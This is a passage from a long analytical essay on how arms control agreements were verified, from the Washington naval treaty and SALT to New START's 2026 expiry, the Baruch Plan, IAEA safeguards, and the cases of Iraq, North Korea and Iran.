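| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The signatories also agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years, with exceptions for two British ships and a few French and Italian ones. In 1924, the US Navy used the battleship *Washington*, about three-quarters finished, as a target and sank it. American and Japanese shipyards turned four other unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers.

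Most of the bargaining was about Japan's share. Its delegates asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, which their naval staff thought they needed to defeat an American fleet that had just crossed the Pacific. But American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams, so the Americans, unlike the states in Fearon's model, knew that the delegates could settle for 60. Japan accepted 60 per cent, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, including those in the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong.

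The article *The Purposes of Arms Control* gives two interpretations of this bargain. One is that the limits on ships and bases favoured stability by making attack across the Pacific harder for both sides. The other is that the United States and Britain used the ratio to lock in an advantage over Japan. These interpretations are compatible. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 per cent partly because he expected Japan to fall further behind in an unlimited race.

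### Why nobody needed inspectors

The treaty did not provide for inspections. Coe and Vaynman quote British, American and French officials who thought them unnecessary for large ships. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers would report it long before it was ready. In 1932 the British Admiralty wrote that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships and the size of their guns.

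Cheating in this repeated game would also have gained little and would probably have been detected. One extra battleship of the maximum size would have added less than 7 per cent to the British or American total, and the other side would have had time to lay down its own.

Spies were much worse at measuring ships than at counting them. The Admiralty accepted that it could miss small excesses in tonnage and thought these hardly mattered, but some excesses turned out to be fairly large. Japan announced its *Mogami* cruisers at 8,500 tons, about 1,000 tons less than the design, and Germany declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when it was nearly 42,000. Japan later hid the size and the 18-inch guns of the *Yamato*, begun after the limits had lapsed, until well into the Second World War. The Admiralty was therefore too confident about guns, at least when a government was determined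 to hide them. But no country secretly built a whole extra fleet, the violation that could have upset the balance.

### Cruisers, and Japan's departure

The Washington treaty did not limit the number of warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches. Few navies had ships that large below the battleship class in 1922, but all five signatories soon began building cruisers of exactly that size. Carriers under 10,000 tons did not count towards the ceilings either, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to weigh less than that.

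A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to close the cruiser loophole because Britain and the United States could not agree on terms, though both had honoured the battleship limits. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific, and each proposed a rule that suited its own geography.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 finally covered cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It allowed the United States 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and gave all three the same submarine tonnage. It also extended the halt in battleship construction to the end of 1936 and reduced the American and British fleets to 15 battleships each and the Japanese fleet to 9. France and Italy stayed out of the tonnage limits because they could not agree on whether Italy deserved equality with France.

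Japan was allowed nearly 70 per cent of the American tonnage in the newly limited categories combined, but only 60 per cent in the largest cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted this over the objections of the naval general staff. In November 1930 a nationalist shot him, and he died the next year. Officers who opposed the treaties then gained control of the navy and forced out many who had supported them. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, which the United States and Britain refused. Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal that December and walked out of a new conference in London in January 1936.

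The United States, Britain and France signed another treaty that March, but it limited only the size of individual ships, not of whole fleets. The older ceilings expired at the end of the year. Coe and Vaynman attribute the collapse to political change in Germany and Japan. That explains the timing, but Japanese opponents of the treaties had resented the ratio from the start. Better monitoring would not have helped, since Japan left openly.

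The naval treaties changed behaviour. Governments destroyed ships they had already spent heavily on, and the three leading navies began almost no battleships for over a decade. Hughes's figure of 1.9 million tons overstates the effect, because it included old ships due for retirement and new ones that legislatures might never have paid for. The United States did not even build up to all its limits in the early 1930s. The treaties also moved some spending into cruisers, though Coe and Vaynman conclude that the powers spent less on large warships while other arming continued.

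### Armies and aircraft between the wars

The same governments failed to limit their armies and air forces. Conscription let a country turn civilians into soldiers quickly, and factories that made airliners could soon make bombers. Spies could count the aircraft on an airfield but could not tell how many more a country would have after six months of mobilisation.

Inspections might have told governments what they could not see from outside. After the First World War, the victors sent officers into Germany to supervise its disarmament, and both British and French officials thought this had worked. At the League of Nations disarmament talks, France insisted on similar checks for any new limits on land and air forces, but Britain refused to open its own forces to inspectors.

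The British had few extra weapons to hide, but they worried that inspectors would discover shortages. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would reveal how little that promise was worth. American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn the state of their defences in the Philippines.

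Coe and Vaynman make a good case that secrecy was an obstacle, since they quote internal documents in which officials had little reason to pretend. It is less clear that secrecy was the decisive obstacle. Germany wanted equality with France, and France wanted to keep its lead. Inspectors could have verified either arrangement without resolving that disagreement. Germany left the talks in October 1933, after Hitler came to power, and the talks soon collapsed.

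### Counting missile silos from orbit

By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with missiles, and both were beginning to build defences against them. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he was under pressure to build such defences and more offensive missiles to overcome Soviet defences. Perkovich's *No Losers* quotes his warning that both countries would incur "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. This exchange led to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT.

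The two governments signed the first agreements in May 1972 and relied on national technical means, chiefly photographic satellites, to verify them. A missile silo takes a long time to dig and is easy to see from above. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to deliberately conceal its forces. Without the second promise, cheap roofs and camouflage could have undermined the agreements.

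Johnson's government had proposed a similar freeze in 1964, without success. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites, which made the deal verifiable. That is plausible, but the Soviet missile buildup had also made the terms acceptable to Moscow. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have left Moscow far behind. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States.

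The agreements that followed counted different things:

| Agreement | Main limits | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | United States: 1,054 land-based and 710 submarine-based missile launchers. Soviet Union: 1,618 and 950. | Satellites and other national technical means |
| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, later 2,250, with lower limits for those with multiple warheads | National technical means |
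| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means and on-site inspections |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each | National technical means, inspections and data exchanges |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each by 2012 | None of its own |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and bombers, 800 including those not deployed | National technical means, inspections and data exchanges |

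The limits in SALT I mostly matched what the two countries already planned. The United States had stopped adding land-based launchers in 1967, and the Soviet ceiling included silos still under construction. The accompanying Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty probably changed more. The United States had planned a dozen defended sites, and the treaty limited each country to two, later one. But the American system worked poorly and the army shut down its only site in 1976, so Congress might have abandoned the larger plan even without the treaty.

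### More warheads on the same missiles

Satellite photographs showed how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The United States began deploying missiles with several warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed. With three warheads each, 550 American Minuteman III missiles carried 1,650. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could carry ten, so 308 silos could hold 3,080 warheads.

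When the two countries signed SALT I, the United States had somewhat under 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,500. By 1990 they had 10,563 and 10,271 under START's counting rules. As with cruisers in the 1920s, the competition continued in a category the agreement did not limit. SALT I left out warheads partly because they were hard to see, and partly because the Americans were ahead in multiple warheads and had little wish to give up their lead.

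Domestic politics added to the arms spending. According to Perkovich, American presidents usually win military and congressional support for a treaty by funding weapons that it doesn't restrict. Senator Stuart Symington complained in early 1972 that the government was using the SALT talks to pressure Congress into "heavy additional arms expenditures".

SALT II dealt with the warhead problem through a counting rule. If either country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. Missiles sent radio data to the ground during tests, and the other side could intercept it, so Soviet encryption of this data became a serious dispute. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) lists the encryption and a new missile, the SS-25, as Soviet violations of SALT II, and the construction of a radar at Krasnoyarsk as a violation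 of the ABM Treaty.

The United States kept negotiating, contrary to the grim trigger strategy, and reached two more treaties with the Soviet Union, which admitted the radar violation only in 1989. Egel and Vaynman infer that cheating need not prevent later agreements. This is right for violations that leave the balance roughly unchanged. Washington could tolerate a misplaced radar while it disputed the violation, but a few hundred hidden missiles would have been harder to accept.

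### Inspectors at the factory gate

Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count from space. The Soviet SS-20 travelled on a truck and could move at night. In the first round of talks on such missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet government refused. American officials then concluded that they could not accept such inspections either, because of what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories, including stealth technology.

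The second round produced a narrower scheme. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the Americans proposed intensive inspection of a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. This mattered at Votkinsk because the SS-25, a legal missile the Soviet Union assembled there, had a first stage much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors lived outside the plant's gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

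Soviet views had changed too. Gorbachev and his colleagues decided that military objections to inspection were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting the country. Egel and Vaynman also mention an older fear, weaker by the mid-1980s, that openness to Western audiences would lead Soviet citizens to doubt the system. The two governments signed the INF Treaty in 1987, while relations were still tense. The trade-off between openness and security therefore depends partly on how valuable leaders think their secrets are, as well as on the weapon.

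The INF Treaty changed behaviour more clearly than any of the others. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and many were modern weapons that neither military wanted to retire. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over a new Russian missile that broke the range limits. Perkovich suggests that a state may start cheating on a treaty when the military balance has shifted against it since it signed, and that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. He also points out that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to leave them, as it did in 2002 when it withdrew from the ABM Treaty although Russia was complying.

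### From START to New START

START I, signed in 1991, was the first of these treaties to reduce long-range forces. It assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could check that a missile carried no more than its assigned number. New START, signed in 2010, instead counted the warheads actually on each missile. Inspectors chose a missile at a base and counted the objects under its nose cone, though the hosts could cover these objects to hide their shape. Each bomber counted as one warhead, no matter how many it could carry.

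Checks under New START involved 18 on-site inspections a year and two exchanges of data, according to Straight Arrow News (*US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). Satellites remained essential, but they could not have supported this way of counting on their own.

By Perkovich's figures, the American and Soviet stockpiles fell from peaks of about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads to roughly 4,000 each. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, argues that the two governments decided, as relations improved, that they could manage with fewer weapons, and then wrote the lower numbers into treaties. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 supports this view, because President George W. Bush had already announced the American cuts the previous November and the treaty added no inspections.

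But a government may be willing to cut its forces only if it expects its rival to do the same. The Federation of American Scientists reports in *The Aftermath* that the United States and Russia both planned their modernisation programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits. Both also kept missiles and bombers with room for many more warheads, and filling them could nearly double the deployed arsenals. New START may therefore have had little effect on how many warheads each side wanted in 2010, while giving both a reason not to prepare for the worst afterwards. A treaty of this kind changes behaviour mainly when relations deteriorate, as they did after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

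### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, demanding that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that future talks cover British and French weapons. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States then did the same. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

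Russia seems to have more or less kept to the limits. The US State Department found no large-scale activity above them, but judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists notes that American officials reached this finding through national technical means alone. Those means were good enough to raise a suspicion about a few warheads, but not to confirm it or rule it out.

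In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Donald Trump called it a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited American or Russian strategic weapons. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament six days after the expiry that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. This is again an assurance game, but neither side now has inspections or data exchanges to help it judge whether the other is complying.

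The United States objected to the treaty's scope. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno complained that it did not cover Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal. RFE/RL quoted him as saying that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". China replied that the two larger powers should cut first.

If either country decided to expand its deployed arsenal, the speed would vary greatly by weapon. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, while doubling the 400 on its land-based missiles would take longer still. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. None of these steps requires a new silo, so the counting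 method that made SALT I possible would miss much of the change.

By late July, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, was accusing Washington of preparing to use this spare capacity. He conceded that the Americans were not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, according to a report on the Russian news site Vesti (Mamrov 2026, *Gatilov*).

Some contacts have continued. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in October. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) also describes quiet American talks with China about its arsenal and about an alleged Chinese nuclear test in 2020. Chinese officials partly denied news reports that the two countries had discussed visits to each other's test sites or weapons laboratories, saying that they had proposed no such visits.

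On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces, promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war, but contains no limits or timetable. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Kommersant's *Ryabkov* (2026) reports, Putin's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, whether with the United States alone or with China as well, though he thought the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer.

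Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a US group that campaigns for such treaties, called the result "woefully insufficient". In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he proposes that all five powers freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the US and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. Satellites could monitor a freeze on missiles and bombers fairly easily, but the pledge he proposes alongside it, to add no warheads to existing missiles, would be much harder to check.

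The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes an interview in which Trump said that China would agree to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and that this was "a hard thing" for him to do. He did not emphasise verification that morning. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks.

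## Nuclear weapons: from the Baruch Plan to inspected non-proliferation

In the 1970s, governments could count missile silos by satellite but could not detect the material inside a warhead that way. Eight kilograms of plutonium, enough for a bomb, would make a ball about nine centimetres across. To control nuclear weapons at their source, governments had to let foreign inspectors into the mines, reactors and plants that the material comes from. They first negotiated over this in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb.

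### The Baruch Plan

The American proposal grew out of the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), produced by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had the most influence on the report. The committee doubted that inspectors could police nuclear plants belonging to rival governments, because the same plant could supply a power station or a bomb. It proposed that an international authority run the dangerous activities and leave the safe ones to individual countries.

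Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an authority to control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant able to make bomb material in dangerous quantities, and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives, so its staff would know at least as much as any government about what to look for.

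International ownership would have made inspection simpler. If only the international authority could run enrichment plants, inspectors who found one run by anyone else would not have to determine its purpose. Baruch called such a plant "an unambiguous danger signal". The rule would have removed both military and civilian uses from national control, avoiding the difficulty of telling them apart that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

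Baruch estimated that a government which seized one of the authority's plants could make a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Punishment therefore had to be quick. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto it, so Baruch insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole system was working.

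### Who gives up what first

The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946. If it had given them up before inspections began, the Soviet Union could have kept building its own in secret. President Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm.

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet government would have had to stop its own project, hand over its uranium and admit inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. The inspectors would also have learned where Soviet mines and factories were, which could have helped the United States target them. Nothing guaranteed that the Americans would then give up their bombs. Baruch had made this conditional on an "adequate" system of control and on American constitutional processes, so a later president or Senate could have judged the controls inadequate. Even after disarming, the United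 States would have kept its knowledge of how to build bombs, which the Soviet Union did not yet have.

Baruch proposed to proceed in stages, which can ease this kind of problem. Suppose each side gains 10 from the other's concessions and loses 6 by making its own. If the Soviet Union makes all its concessions at once, the United States can avoid losing 6 by making none. If they divide the exchange into ten equal steps, with the Soviet Union moving first in each, the United States saves only 0.6 by cheating at the first step and forfeits a net gain of 0.4 from each of the nine later steps, or 3.6. But at the tenth step the United States has nothing left to forfeit, so the Soviet government would expect it to cheat and would not take that step. The ninth step then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out that step and every earlier one.

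Carrying out an agreement in stages works only if something valuable continues after the last stage, or if someone can punish cheating. Nuclear disarmament is also hard to divide into stages, because a country with the world's last three bombs still has a monopoly.

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. He called for a ban on making and using atomic weapons that would also "provide for destruction of existing stores", as quoted in a telegram from the US ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). The Americans would have had to destroy theirs within three months, before any inspection system existed. Each plan left the riskier step to the other government. Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. One objection was that the authority would decide by majority vote and the United States could count on the majority (Nuremberg.Media, *Andrei Gromyko Flatly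 Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations*, 2021). The Soviet Union would have been the most likely target of any punishment, and would have had no veto to block it.

Historians disagree about whether either side wanted an agreement. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Soviet Union was secretly building its own bomb throughout the talks, using information its spies had obtained from the laboratory. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, has doubted that a different American approach would have kept Stalin from building a bomb. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. Barton Bernstein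 argued in 1974 that neither government would take the risks the other required. His explanation could hold even if both governments sincerely wanted an agreement, since they would have had the same difficulty over who went first.

### A narrower bargain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with much smaller powers than the authority Baruch had proposed. Governments kept their own nuclear plants, and the agency helped them use nuclear energy and checked that they did not misuse the materials and facilities under its safeguards. Several proposals for governing AI use the IAEA as a model.

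By 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, allowed only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

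Like the Baruch Plan, the Non-Proliferation Treaty left disarmament by the states with bombs until last, this time without a timetable. Many states without bombs accepted this because they worried more about their neighbours than about the superpowers. Two neighbours are in an assurance game if each would rather do without the bomb but fears that the other is building one, and inspections can reassure them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The members made the treaty permanent in 1995, although the nuclear powers still had thousands of weapons.

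### How safeguards work

A government under full safeguards declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. For each plant and period, inspectors compare what should be there with what they find:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Inspectors check the figures by weighing and sampling the material and measuring its radiation. Cameras and seals help show that nobody moved any of it between visits.

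The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium, this is 8 kg; the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. Inspectors try to detect that such an amount is missing before the country could turn it into a weapon, so how quickly they must do so depends on how much processing the material still needs.

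| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These deadlines do the job of Δ in Fearon's model, the delay before others can detect a violation and respond.

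Measurement errors make it hard to detect theft from large plants. Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel handles 5,000 kg a year, and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 50 kg. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft, with only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the missing amount must be about 3.3 standard errors, or 165 kg, which is more than twenty significant quantities. Taking stock more often helps, but inspectors at such a plant also depend on cameras and seals.

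The IAEA cannot punish a violator. Its board of 35 governments can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium there and elsewhere. One of its methods used huge electromagnets, a technique from the wartime American programme that few people expected anyone to revive. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks taking the equipment away.

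Coe and Vaynman judge that Iraq had come very close to a bomb, and that American intelligence had not known how advanced the programme was. Routine inspections had accounted for the material Iraq declared, but such inspections can miss undeclared uranium being enriched in the building next door. The IAEA had a legal right to request special inspections elsewhere, but it had not used this right to look for secret plants and had little information about where to look.

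The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if already at the site. They can also take swabs from walls and equipment, because enrichment leaves tiny particles that are very hard to clean away. The host may cover displays or restrict access to protect commercial and military secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. This reduces the transparency-security trade-off, though hosts and inspectors can still disagree about what the inspectors need to see.

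More than 140 states now apply the protocol. But it is voluntary, and a state with something to hide has the most reason to refuse, so the clean records of most states that accept it are weak evidence that it deters anyone.

### Why Iraq still obstructed inspectors

American investigators concluded after the 2003 war that Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it hoped to resume them when sanctions ended. Iraq still kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect his life and his government.

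The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq's presidential palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office guarded Saddam and also had the job of concealing the weapons programmes. Most of the obstructed visits involved places like these. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

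Senior American officials saw Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq had earlier deceived inspectors so well that a lack of evidence did not reassure these officials. It had concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections, and the United States would have had no reason for war. The claim about Iraq is plausible, but the one about the United States is doubtful. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and the head of the IAEA reported the following March that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. Official US policy since 1998 had been to seek Saddam's removal, so the Iraqi government could not be confident that compliance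 would save it.

### Suppliers and allies

The NPT did not stop states outside it from using imported technology to make nuclear explosives. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published common rules for nuclear sales.

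Nuclear exporters faced a race to the bottom on safeguards. If one country demanded strict safeguards, the customer could buy from another that demanded fewer, and the strict country would lose the sale without making the world safer. Common rules removed much of the advantage of demanding less. After the discoveries in Iraq, the Nuclear Suppliers Group added controls on equipment with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses, and began to require IAEA safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities before it could buy a reactor.

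The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, but its rules are not legally binding. In 2008, under American pressure, it exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards. Export controls can also fail without any member openly breaking the rules. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private firms and workshops in several countries. The controls make a bomb more expensive and slower to build, which gives other governments more opportunity to intervene.

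Some states that had the industry to build a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, relied on American protection instead. An ally that protects a state can also put pressure on it. In the mid-1970s the United States warned South Korea that buying a French plant for extracting plutonium would endanger their alliance, and Seoul dropped the purchase. Taiwan gave up a secret programme in 1988, after an informant inside it had told the United States how far it had advanced.

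### Nine states instead of twenty-five

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Five are recognised by the NPT as nuclear-weapon states, and the other four are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and about thirty countries have at some time explored acquiring nuclear weapons. Comparing the early forecasts with today's total overstates the treaty's effect, because the forecasts relied heavily on which countries would be able to build a bomb, and many of those turned out not to want one.

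Each of the usual explanations fits some of these countries and fails for others:

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty and its inspections | Many able states joined and never started a programme | Iraq, Libya and North Korea pursued bombs as members |
| Superpower pressure | South Korea, Taiwan | Israel, India and Pakistan built bombs anyway |
| Protection by an ally | West Germany, Japan | Britain and France built bombs inside NATO |
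| Lack of interest | Sweden dropped its plans without joining an alliance | South Korea and Taiwan were interested until the United States stopped them |

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) attributes the regime to collusion between the superpowers. Some historical evidence supports this explanation. The Soviet Union and the United States submitted identical drafts of the NPT in 1967, at the height of the Vietnam War. Moscow badly wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and Washington did not want its allies starting nuclear wars that it would have to finish. In 1977, a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, and Western governments pressed South Africa into abandoning the test.

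Even together, the superpowers could not always prevent proliferation. South Africa still built its bombs in secret. The superpowers also made exceptions, as when the United States largely tolerated Pakistan's programme during the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. The non-proliferation regime outlasted the Soviet Union. France, China and South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and 1992, and the Additional Protocol followed.

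Outside pressure is a weaker explanation in the case of Argentina and Brazil. Both had secretive nuclear programmes under military rule. After returning to civilian government, they set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other, which gave them the mutual reassurance they needed years before either joined the NPT.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in a 2016 statistical study that states in the NPT were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the greater readiness of states with little interest in such weapons to join. That suggests the treaty itself had some effect. It probably most influenced undecided governments that wanted to know what their neighbours were doing. It did much less to restrain a government determined to have a bomb, unless a powerful state was willing to use the inspectors' findings.

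### North Korea leaves

In North Korea, the inspectors did detect the problem. The country joined the NPT in 1985, after the Soviet Union made this a condition for supplying reactors. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times and so might have more than it declared. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and the next month it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal from the treaty.

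North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before the notice ran out. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. That deal broke down in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It gave one day's notice because it had already served the rest before the suspension. It tested a bomb in 2006 and now has several dozen warheads.

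The IAEA reported North Korea's violation to the Security Council in 1993 and again in 2003. China opposed sanctions, and the Council imposed none until North Korea began testing in 2006. Military action was also unattractive, since North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. Earlier detection would have done little to change either obstacle. The treaty's exit clause also let a state acquire technology as a member and then leave to use it openly.

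### Iran and the lost stockpile

Iran has remained in the NPT. The IAEA board first reported it to the Security Council in 2006 over undeclared nuclear activities, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. The Council suspended these sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began enriching to 60 per cent and stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

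By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Enrichment to 60 per cent is a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. The stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, estimated that it could be enough for ten bombs, but stressed that this did not mean Iran had one.

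Inspectors could count this material because they still had access to the plants that made it. They had less success investigating Iran's past activities. Western officials suspected that uranium traces at undeclared sites came from a secret pre-2003 weapons programme, and Iran did not cooperate with the investigation. The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral in 20*, 2026), and the United States later joined the attacks.

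The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating and caused inspectors to lose track of the stockpile. Later that month Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA, objecting that the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. By November 2026 inspectors had not seen the stockpile for about seventeen months, although they aim to detect a loss of this kind of material within one month.

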